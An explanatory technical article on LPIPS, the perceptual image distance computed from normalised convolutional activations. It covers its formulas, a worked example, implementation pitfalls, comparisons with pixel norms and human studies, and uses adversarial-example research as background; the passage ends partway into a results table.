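# Judging whether an image change is imperceptible from normalised convolutional activations

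## What an imperceptible change is, and to whom

A change to an image is imperceptible when people who compare the original with the altered copy cannot tell them apart. Computer-vision researchers often have to decide whether a change is imperceptible, usually without asking anyone. One common method passes both images through a convolutional neural network, a program that has learned to recognise pictures from examples, and compares the numbers that arise inside it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard version, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A low LPIPS value means that the two images produce nearly the same numbers inside the network, but it does not establish that people would fail to see the change.

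### From pixels to activations

A colour image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The layer slides each kernel across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A simple function then adjusts the sum, most often by replacing negative values with zero. The result, called an activation, is large where the patch under the kernel resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a particular slant.

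One kernel produces one map of activations, called a channel. AlexNet, a 2012 network that researchers still use to compute LPIPS, has 96 kernels in its first layer. Each is 11 pixels square and moves four pixels at a time. On an image 227 pixels square, that makes (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, or 3,025 in total, with 96 activations at each, one per channel. The next layer takes these activations as its input, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. In a classifier, the last layers turn the activations into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the output.

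LPIPS compares two images using the activations of several layers. Before the comparison, it scales the vector of channel values at each position to unit length.

### The size of a change in pixels

A simpler approach, which needs no network, is to subtract one image from the other and measure the size of the difference. For example, an image of three grey pixels might have values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If an altered copy has values 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76, the differences are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, here √(0.0009 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest difference, ignoring sign, here 0.04.

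The two norms can rank changes differently. If another copy changes only the middle pixel, by 0.05, its L2 norm is 0.05, the same as the first copy's, but its L-infinity norm is 0.05 instead of 0.04. If a further copy brightens all three pixels by 0.04, its L-infinity norm is 0.04, the same as the first copy's, but its L2 norm is about 0.07. An L-infinity limit restricts how much each pixel can change but allows every pixel to change by that amount, while an L2 limit restricts the combined change, even if most of it is in one pixel. Papers often write L-infinity limits as fractions of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

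Neither norm depends on what the picture shows. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would turn two photographs into static without changing either norm.

### Adversarial examples

Small changes became a research subject in their own right after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a classifier labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make the classifier output that label. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They called these copies adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255.

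The effect depends on how a change is chosen as well as on its size. In the same work, a classifier still identified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Much smaller changes, found by search, reduced its accuracy to zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a large photograph classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one step in 255, which no viewer could detect.

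Theory also gives a reason to expect such weaknesses. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for convolutional networks with random weights and under fairly mild conditions, a typical input x with d numbers has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image. A colour image 224 pixels square has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388, so a change of about a quarter of one per cent of the image's norm is enough, up to a constant factor. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. It supports the experimental results, but experiments are still needed because it does not cover trained weights.

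NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines adversarial examples in its taxonomy of attacks as inputs that resemble the original, "e.g., according to certain distance metrics", but alter the model's prediction. It adds that they often remain imperceptible to humans. Checking the prediction only requires running the classifier, but checking imperceptibility takes a person. Zhang and colleagues' participants needed about three seconds per judgement, so judging each of the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, the usual training collection, just once would take 45 days without a break. A search for adversarial examples tries many candidates per image, and training a classifier to resist them requires repeating the search throughout training. The search also needs to know in which direction to move each pixel to make the change less visible. A formula gives this direction, whereas a participant's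 answer of "same" or "different" does not.

### The true perceptual distance and its stand-in

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wrote down what such a formula would have to approximate. They define a true perceptual distance d\*(x, x′), meaning how different two images appear to humans, and a perceptibility threshold ε\*. People cannot distinguish x from x′ as long as

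d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*.

The threshold may vary from one image to another. Nobody can compute d\*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS, and replace ε\* with a chosen number ε. LPIPS may rank changes differently than people would, and even where the ranking is right, the cut-off ε may be too high or too low.

A single d\* is a simplification. Zhang and colleagues point out that judgements of similarity depend on context and may not behave like a distance at all. For example, a red circle could be judged closer to a red square or to a blue circle. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and under what conditions. Someone who sees each image for one second may miss a change that is obvious to someone who can switch back and forth between them.

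Two kinds of experiment compare a computed distance with people's judgements. In a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, people see an original and two altered versions and pick the version closer to the original. In a just-noticeable-difference (JND) test, people see two images in turn and say whether they are the same. Only the JND test bears directly on the threshold, because 2AFC participants must pick a version even if both changes are plainly visible or neither is.

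Many papers run no such test and instead borrow a cut-off, and these cut-offs disagree. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats images as similar below an LPIPS of 0.2 and as noticeably different above 0.3. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5, and so describes changes with values of up to 0.29 as well within the imperceptible range. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, is more careful. Its alterations at a limit of 16/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.24, but the paper declines to call any of its alterations imperceptible, because a low value "supports a claim of lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility".

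### Three claims about one change

Someone who calls a change "imperceptible" in this literature may be making any of three claims:

- People do not notice the change.
- The activations of the measuring network, the network that LPIPS uses, barely move.
- The output of the classifier under test, the network whose reaction is in question, stays the same.

A claim about what people perceive needs an experiment with viewers, a claim about activations needs a distance calculation, and a claim about the classifier's output needs a run of the classifier. The network used to measure the distance may also be the classifier under test, or the two may be separate.

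A change that a viewer does not notice can still alter a network's label or its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it derives the label. For example, when a camera turns by a tiny angle, the picture may shift by one pixel, losing a column at one edge and gaining one at the other, but it looks the same to a viewer. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulated such shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 5.5 per cent of the time, and at least one such shift changed the label for about 13.5 per cent of the photographs. The paper also used the network's internal representation to retrieve the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. A random one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture 24 per cent of the time, so the representation often moved far enough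 to match another photograph while the label stayed the same. This test is sensitive, since pictures of one class can be nearly tied for closest, and it does not show that LPIPS would have been large.

Newer systems that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one of them whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. Its answer changed from "yes" to "no" after a barely visible shift of two pixels. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at least once for 19 per cent of 560 images.

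Conversely, a change that anyone would see can leave a model's output the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, wrote text across images to suggest an answer to a question-answering model. The model kept its original answer in about four trials out of five, although its internal representation changed much more on average than it did under small shifts.

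LPIPS can also be low when the output changes drastically. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used LPIPS to judge how noticeable changes were to the screens of Atari games played by trained agents. In BankHeist, moving the screen by one pixel along each axis gave an average LPIPS distance of only 0.049 but reduced the agent's performance by about 98 per cent on her scale. LPIPS itself can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that small changes can reverse which image a metric scores as closer to the original, while human opinion stays the same.

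### Measurement and certificate

The word "certify" causes a further confusion. An LPIPS value is a measurement on one pair of images, and it carries no guarantee about any other pair. A certificate, in the definition of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, is a mathematical proof that no change in a specified set alters the prediction. For a classifier f, an image x and an L2 limit r, it establishes that

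f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r.

Testing cases one by one cannot establish this. If each colour value in an image 224 pixels square can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are already up to 3 to the power of 150,528 altered images.

The three-pixel image shows how a proof can cover them all. Suppose a toy classifier adds twice the first pixel and twice the third, subtracts the second, and outputs "bright" if the total exceeds 2.1. The original scores 1.00 + 1.60 − 0.20 = 2.40. The first altered copy has a measured score of 2.38, so its label stays the same. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change with L2 norm s can alter the total by at most s × √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3s. Lowering the total from 2.40 to 2.1 therefore requires s to be at least 0.1. Every change smaller than 0.1 leaves the label at "bright", including those nobody has tried. Tight limits of this kind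 are far harder to obtain for real networks because they stack many layers.

Failing to find an adversarial example does not certify that none exists. Defensive distillation, a method of hardening classifiers, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded every time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a method may fail to certify a stable input, so a missing certificate does not prove a weakness. Some methods give guarantees that hold only with a stated probability, including randomised smoothing, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) lists among the common approaches.

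Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a valid certificate rules out a change of label within the set but does not show that the label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image, and an adversarial example can receive one for its wrong label.

Such proofs also require a formula for the quantity they bound. Networks have one, so researchers can try to prove limits on how far activations move or on when an output changes. No such formula is known for human vision, so the claim that people do not notice a change rests on experiments with viewers and on the assumption that their answers hold for images they never saw.

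## Computing the distance step by step

Once the activations at each position have unit length, software computes the layer-wise distance by subtracting one image's activations from the other's, squaring the differences, averaging over positions, and summing over layers. Zhang and colleagues also multiply each channel by a weight. Laidlaw and colleagues use no weights and take a square root at the end, so the two versions give different distances for the same pair of images.

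### Preparing the images

The two images must have the same height and width, because they are compared position by position. The official software package, documented by Zhang, Isola and colleagues in *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, requires red, green and blue values from −1 (none of that colour) to 1 (full brightness).

The code then centres the values by subtracting each colour's average over a collection of photographs and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Researchers usually train classifiers on photographs centred in this way, so the measuring network needs its inputs in the same form. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, a compact public version of the procedure, uses an average of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red, on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 0 becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12, and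 a value of 1 becomes 2.25. Laidlaw and colleagues take the average and standard deviation from whichever data set they are working on, and they centre the images after altering them.

### Choosing the layers

Both teams use AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper classifier from 2014. They take AlexNet's activations from all five convolutional layers, after the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. Each block ends with max pooling, which halves the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each small square. The teams take the activations just before each pooling step. For ResNet-50, Laidlaw and colleagues use the outputs of its four main stages. Zhang and colleagues did not test ResNet-50; their third network was SqueezeNet, a very small classifier.

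| Network | Layers compared | Channels in each |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv1 to conv5, after ReLU | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 |
| VGG-16 | relu1_2, relu2_2, relu3_3, relu4_3, relu5_3 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 512 |
| ResNet-50 | outputs of conv2_x, conv3_x, conv4_x, conv5_x | 256, 512, 1024, 2048 |

The AlexNet in the official package is a 2014 revision, so its first layer has 64 channels instead of the 96 in the 2012 original.

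### The two formulas

Let yₗₚ be the list of channel values at position p of layer l. Dividing the list by its Euclidean length gives the normalised activations:

ŷₗₚ = yₗₚ / ‖yₗₚ‖₂

A prime marks the same quantity for the altered copy. If layer l is Hₗ positions high and Wₗ positions wide, the squared form of Zhang and colleagues is

D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/(HₗWₗ)) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₚ − ŷ′ₗₚ)‖₂²

Here wₗ holds one weight per channel, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

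Laidlaw and colleagues first collect everything about an image in one long list, φ(x). It contains every normalised activation ŷₗₚ, divided by √(HₗWₗ). The root form is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two such lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Squaring d turns each factor 1/√(HₗWₗ) into 1/(HₗWₗ), so d² equals D when all the weights are 1.

Dividing by HₗWₗ keeps a layer with many positions from outweighing a layer with few. For a 224×224-pixel image, relu1_2 in VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and relu5_3 has 196, so one position in the later layer counts 256 times as much as one in the earlier layer.

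Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. VGG-16 needs 1,472 of them, one for each channel in the table. The published formula multiplies by the weight before squaring, but torch-fidelity's code squares first, then multiplies. The results agree if the stored weight is the square of the weight in the formula, so that 0.5 in the formula is 0.25 in the code. Anyone who puts the stored weights into the published formula will square them a second time.

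Zhang and colleagues use the name LPIPS for several variants. Their package supplies the one that keeps the classifier fixed and learns only the channel weights. For the others, they trained the whole network on the human judgements, starting from either an existing classifier or random values. The package also has a setting that weights all channels equally.

### A worked example

This example uses a toy network with two layers and two channels in each. Layer 1 has a single position, where the image change turns the activations (3, 4) into (4, 3). Layer 2 has two positions. The activations at one stay the same, and those at the other change from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

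| Layer and position | Original | Altered | Original at unit length | Altered at unit length | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, only position | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.080 |
| Layer 2, position A | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| Layer 2, position B | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.586 |

In layer 1, both lists have length √(9 + 16) = 5. The normalised activations differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. In layer 2, the differences at position B are 0.707 and −0.293, and their squares add up to 0.586. Averaging with the unchanged position halves this to 0.293. Without weights, the squared form of the distance is 0.08 + 0.293 = 0.373, and the root form is √0.373 = 0.611.

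A weight of 0.5 on the second channel of layer 1 would lower that layer's contribution from 0.08 to 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.05.

For a single pair of images, the unweighted root-form distance is the square root of the unweighted squared-form distance, so 0.25 in squared form is 0.5 in root form. An average over many pairs cannot be converted this way without the individual distances. For example, if two pairs have squared-form distances of 0.01 and 0.49, the average is 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, but the root-form distances are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4.

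### The distance as an angle

Each contribution depends only on the angle between the two lists of activations. For two lists a and b of length one, multiplying out the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos θ)

where a·b is the sum of the channel-by-channel products and θ is the angle between the lists. In layer 1 of the example, the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and 2(1 − 0.96) = 0.08, as before. The angle is about 16 degrees. At position B it is 45 degrees. Zhang and colleagues note that with all weights at 1 their formula is "equivalent to computing cosine distance". With the usual definition of cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, it is exactly twice that.

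Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the products in a·b are never negative and the cosine is at least 0. The squared difference at a position is therefore at most 2, and so is the average over a layer. Without weights, the squared form is at most 10 for the five layers of AlexNet or VGG-16, and at most 8 for the four stages of ResNet-50. The limits for the root form are √10 ≈ 3.16 and √8 ≈ 2.83. With activations taken before ReLU, cosines could be as low as −1 and contributions as high as 4.

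### What normalisation discards

Dividing the activation vector at a position by its length removes the overall strength of the response and keeps the proportions between channels. If the vector changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) or (0.3, 0.4), the normalised activations stay at (0.6, 0.8), so that position adds nothing to the distance.

In a simplified network, normalisation can hide a change to the entire picture. Suppose each layer applies its kernels and then ReLU, with no biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) and no centring of the input. Halving every pixel value halves every sum in the first layer. ReLU keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero, so the activations halve too. The same happens in each later layer, because its inputs are halved. Max pooling preserves this scaling, since the largest of the halved values is half the original maximum. In symbols, y(kx) = k·y(x)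 for every k above 0. The normalised activations therefore stay the same, and both forms of the distance are zero even though the picture is plainly darker.

AlexNet and VGG-16 have biases, and the standard code centres the input, so dimming a photograph generally gives a distance above zero. For example, a red value of 0.8 enters the network as 1.38, but halving it to 0.4 changes the network's input to −0.37 instead of 0.69.

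With centring but without biases, a different change would become undetectable. If every colour value moved halfway towards the average that the code subtracts, all the centred values would halve and the distance would again be zero, even though a viewer would see the picture lose half its contrast and fade towards a warm grey. In real networks, biases prevent this exact cancellation. The remaining distance depends on how large the biases are compared with the activations, so it has to be measured for each image.

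### What normalisation magnifies

Normalisation also makes weak activations count as much as strong ones. If the activations at a position go from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), the normalised activations go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the squared difference is 2, the maximum. The same change, 0.01 less in one channel and 0.01 more in the other, takes the stronger activations (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01). After normalisation, the squared difference there is about 0.0001, so the weak position contributes roughly 20,000 times as much.

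A small change of size s at right angles to a list of activations with Euclidean length r moves the normalised list by about s/r. If the activations are ten times weaker, the same change contributes about a hundred times as much to the squared distance.

Averaging limits the effect of any single position. In a layer with 3,025 positions, the largest possible change at one position adds only 2/3,025, or about 0.0007, to the average. The effect can be larger in a picture with a big uniform area, such as a clear sky, because channels that detect edges respond weakly at thousands of positions. Even there, a channel that responds strongly to blue keeps the length of the activation vector large, so normalisation magnifies changes less.

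Dividing a list of zeros by its length would divide by zero, so torch-fidelity adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the length first. A list of zeros then stays a list of zeros. If a position goes from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0), its squared difference after normalisation is 1. The cosine formula does not apply here because a list of zeros has no direction.

The position of the small constant ε in the formula affects how very weak activations are normalised. *Improve numeric stability of LPIPS* (SkafteNicki, 2023) changed the divisor in TorchMetrics, a widely used collection of measurement code, from √x + ε to √(x + ε), where x is the sum of the squared activations. The slope of √x is infinite at zero, so the earlier version causes trouble when a program needs the slope of the distance, as a search for adversarial examples does. The change also makes very weak activations smaller after normalisation. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, a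 list of length 10⁻⁶ is scaled to a length of 0.9999 under the old formula but only about 0.1 under the new one, because √ε is 10⁻⁵, ten times the list's original length. Two programs that differ only in this formula can therefore disagree about a position with almost no activation.

### Whether it is a distance in the mathematical sense

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The root form satisfies it because φ turns each image into a point and d is the straight-line distance between points.

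The squared form can break the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two images to be no more than the sum of the distances through a third. For example, suppose a single layer has one position, where three images have activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Neighbouring activations are 45 degrees apart, and the outer two are 90 degrees apart. In the squared form, the two short steps are 0.586 each and add up to 1.17, which is less than the direct distance of 2. In the root form, the steps are 0.765 each and add up to 1.53, which is more than the direct distance of 1.41.

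The difference matters when someone makes several small edits in a row and measures each against the image before it. If ten edits each have a squared-form distance of 0.01, each has a root-form distance of 0.1. By the triangle inequality, the root-form distance between the original and final images is at most 1. The limit on the squared-form distance is therefore also 1, which is ten times the sum of the individual squared-form distances. Comparing the final image directly with the original is a safer way to find out how far it has moved.

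A metric must also be zero only when the two things are identical, and both forms fail this requirement. In the simplified network, dimming an image leaves the distance at zero. AlexNet can also give a distance of zero for different images because its first kernels move in four-pixel steps. On an image 230 pixels wide with no added border, 55 kernel positions cover 54 × 4 + 11 = 227 columns. The last three columns never enter the calculation, so repainting them in any colour would leave the distance at zero. The root form is a pseudometric, the mathematical term for a distance that can be zero for different things.

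Images with very different pixels can also have a low but nonzero distance. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, the manual page for the TorchMetrics version, includes an example that uses SqueezeNet to compare images of random noise, each 100 pixels square. Two pairs have distances of 0.1024 and 0.0938, although the colour values in such a pair differ on average by a third of the full range. The low distances make some sense because one field of static looks much like another to a viewer, but they are weak evidence that individual pixels match.

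### What a report has to state

An LPIPS value is hard to interpret without its settings, and omitting any of them can make the measurement impossible to repeat or compare with another. A sufficient description might read "AlexNet trained on ImageNet, activations after the five ReLU layers, learned weights version 0.1, squared form, RGB values from −1 to 1, images 224 pixels square, lpips package 0.1.4."

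The distance depends on how the network was trained, so the network's name alone does not specify it. For tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Laidlaw and colleagues compared average root-form distances over several kinds of adversarial change. The average was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 that they had trained to resist changes within a limit on this distance. Elsewhere in the paper, they set the limit for AlexNet at twice the limit for ResNet-50, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as high. No fixed factor converts one network's distances into another's. When a classifier measures changes to its own inputs during training, the distance changes with every update, so a report also has to identify the saved copy of the network.

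Software packages also differ in their defaults. The *pyiqa.archs.lpips_arch* reference page for IQA-PyTorch, another public version, lists the same default network as the official package but a different input range.

| Software | Default network | Default input range |
|---|---|---|
| lpips 0.1.4, from Zhang and colleagues | AlexNet | −1 to 1 |
| TorchMetrics, from Lightning AI | AlexNet | −1 to 1 |
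| IQA-PyTorch | AlexNet | 0 to 1 |
| torch-fidelity | VGG-16 | 0 to 255 |

TorchMetrics and IQA-PyTorch both have a "normalize" option, which converts images from the 0-to-1 range to the −1-to-1 range and does not control the normalisation of activations. It is off by default in TorchMetrics and on by default in IQA-PyTorch. Someone who moves images already in the −1-to-1 range from TorchMetrics to IQA-PyTorch without changing the default would convert them a second time, turning black into −3, a value that no photograph produces.

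The opposite mistake, passing 0-to-1 images to code that expects the range −1 to 1, became standard practice in research on Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Researchers often use LPIPS to compare the resulting pictures with real ones. *Revising Densification in Gaussian Splatting* (2024) reported that two public code bases, including the original one, produced LPIPS values that were too low, and the original developers confirmed the problem. *Nexels* (2025) traces it to the input range and adds that virtually all work on Gaussian splatting uses the same calculation.

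After centring, red values of 0 and 1 enter the network as −2.12 and 2.25 when the input range is correct. If the range is wrong, they enter as 0.07 and 2.25, so black becomes mid-grey and every difference between two pixels is halved. Because the brightness also shifts and the network has biases, multiplying the published values by a constant cannot correct them.

Researchers have handled the error differently. *Nexels* keeps the faulty calculation to match the rest of the field, and argues that the values are reasonable for comparison as long as every method is treated the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FreeTimeGS++*, also keep images in the 0-to-1 range and say so. *Gaussian Blending* (2025) instead uses the intended range to recompute the values for all the methods it compares. Keeping the error may do little harm to a ranking of methods, but it is a problem for a claim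 of imperceptibility, which compares the value with a fixed cut-off. A value that is too low makes a change look less noticeable than a correct calculation would.

The package and its learned weights have separate version numbers. The package has reached 0.1.4, while the weights come as version 0.0 or 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ask users to state which weights they used. According to IQA-PyTorch's page, version 0.0 "contained a normalization bug", and the official package can still load that version. *ReTouchGS* (2026), a paper on recolouring such scenes, names AlexNet, version 0.1 and the −1-to-1 range in a single sentence. It also explains that it averages over the views of each scene and then over scenes. This detail is useful because an average can hide one conspicuous image among many good ones, and TorchMetrics returns an average over all the pairs it receives unless the user asks for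 separate values.

Shrinking an image can erase a change before the network receives it. Before computing the distance, torch-fidelity can resize both images, and it averages neighbouring pixels when it shrinks them. If alternate pixels are brightened and darkened by four steps out of 255 in a chessboard pattern, halving the width and height averages each block of four pixels into one, so the changes cancel and the distance is zero.

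Rounding can remove a change in a similar way. A search for adversarial examples usually works with fractional colour values, but saving the image rounds them to whole steps. If a value started on a whole step, any change smaller than half a step is lost. The distance should therefore be computed from the saved files, which are the images people will see. torch-fidelity has a setting that requires whole-number input for this reason.

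## How the distance compares with pixel-space norms

LPIPS needs a trained network and a list of settings, while a pixel-space norm needs one subtraction per colour value and a sum. The extra work is worthwhile only if LPIPS matches viewers' judgements more often than the norms do, and it does so by a modest margin. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, LPIPS closes somewhat more than half of the gap between L2 and human agreement, and L2 does nearly as well for some kinds of change.

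### Where pixel norms go wrong

If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same as before. But every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so each colour value changes by 255 levels, the most possible. On a colour image 224 pixels square, the L2 norm of the change is 255 × √150,528, or about 98,900, which is also the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

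Photographs show the same effect less perfectly. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports measurements of two photographs, each 32 pixels square, after a slight shift and rotation. The animals in them still looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

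Changes with the same norm can also look nothing alike. The largest L2 limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on viewers was 2,400, on a scale from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each value by 2,400/√150,528, or about 6 levels, which is a faint change in brightness. Switching one pixel from black to white changes three values by 255 and has a norm of 255 × √3, or about 442. The same limit allows (2,400/442)², or about 30, such pixels, enough for a small white square on a black background.

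Blur is easy to see but small in L2 norm. Suppose a row of grey pixels steps from 100 to 150 at an edge. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours on either side turns the step into a ramp of 110, 120, 130 and 140. Four pixels change, by 10, 20, 20 and 10 levels, and the squares of these changes add up to 1,000. Brightening a whole row of 224 pixels by 10 levels gives a sum of 22,400. The blurred row would need about 22 such edges to reach the same norm, even though the blurred picture looks out of focus and the brightened one stays sharp.

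Convolutional activations respond differently from pixel-space norms to both small shifts and blur. Max pooling lets a strong response move within a small square without affecting later layers. If the four values in a square go from (9, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 9, 0, 0), their L2 difference is 12.7, but the maximum stays at 9. But a response that crosses into the next square does change the result. Blur weakens the channels that respond to fine edges more than those that respond to broad patches of colour, which changes the proportions between channels that LPIPS measures.

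### Testing pixel norms on people

Sharif and colleagues asked whether images within a fixed norm distance of each other always look alike. They recruited 399 people online, who chose one of ten labels for each small image. Separate groups saw the originals, copies altered to fool only a classifier, and copies altered to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

| Size of change | Images | Originals | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
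|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | Photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | Photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand, often turning one digit into another by changing a few strokes' worth of pixels. For the photographs, a program searched for changes of the stated size that pushed SSIM, an older similarity score, either up or down. At the same L2 distance of 6, people recognised 89 per cent of one set and 57 per cent of the other.

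This study set high limits. An L2 norm of 6 on these images is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 28 levels, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 allows changes of about 26 levels, three times the common limit of 8. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might keep people from being misled. Their test measures whether people can name the object, and a viewer can name a dog while noticing that something is wrong with the picture.

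Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested changes closer to the limit of visibility. Participants strengthened a change step by step until they first noticed it. The analysis covered three photographs, ten patterns of change and the 42 participants who passed all the attention checks.

The experiment could rule out a whole family of norms at once. A p-norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 2 gives L2, and as p grows the value approaches L-infinity. If a change moves s colour values by a levels each, its p-norm is

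a × s^(1/p)

Any p-norm gives the same distance for two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount, but people may notice one at a smaller amount than the other. On a photograph of a cat, changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes and 62 levels when they were scattered. On a panda, changes to the red value of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at 57.5 levels, while changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at 31. Noticeability therefore depends on where a change falls and how it combines colours, neither of which affects a p-norm.

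The L2 norm of a just-noticeable change can vary widely with the kind of change. For an image of a macaw, the median was about 1,049 when an adversarial search chose the direction, and about 4,402 when every colour value moved by the same amount. An L2 limit between those values would allow visible adversarial changes and reject invisible uniform ones.

Yet the pixel 3-norm varied less across just-noticeable changes than any other measure that Sen and colleagues tried, including SSIM and a distance between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a photograph classifier. That last-layer distance had a median of 1.8 for scattered red dots on the macaw and 13.6 for an adversarial change, although both were only just noticeable. The adversarial search probably inflated the second figure, since it works by pushing the last layers towards a wrong label. The study did not include LPIPS,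 which normalises activations and also uses early layers, so its results are evidence against the last-layer distance but don't show how well LPIPS would do.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also collected viewers' scores for adversarial images and used the scores to test fifteen possible replacements for the norms.

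### The forced-choice study

The main evidence for LPIPS comes from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS) dataset, which Zhang and colleagues published with the metric. Online workers made forced choices about patches of photographs, each 64 pixels square. The small size kept their attention on low-level appearance rather than the meaning of the whole picture. The workers used their own screens in uncontrolled conditions, but about 90 per cent of them got at least 14 of 15 deliberately obvious comparisons right.

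The alterations came from three sources:

- Ordinary edits, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, JPEG compression, small movements and warps. There were 20 of these and 308 combinations of two.
- Artefacts from 96 neural networks that the team trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour.
- Outputs of real programs for enlarging images (super-resolution), sharpening video, colouring black-and-white pictures and generating frames between two existing ones.

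The training set contains about 151,000 comparisons with two judgements each, and the test set contains about 36,000 with five each, for a total of about 484,000 judgements. Using many different patches with few judgements each covers a wide range of changes, but makes the answer for any single patch noisy.

A measure's score on each test item is the share of people who agree with it. If four of five people preferred the first version, a measure that gives that version the smaller distance scores 80 per cent, and one that gives the second version the smaller distance scores 20 per cent. A person drawn from the same group would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent on average, because one time in five that person would be in the minority. Human agreement is therefore a reference point rather than an upper limit, since a measure that always matched the majority would exceed it. Random guessing scores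 50 per cent on average.

| Measure | Ordinary edits | Network artefacts | Super-resolution | Deblurring | Colourisation | Frame interpolation | Average |
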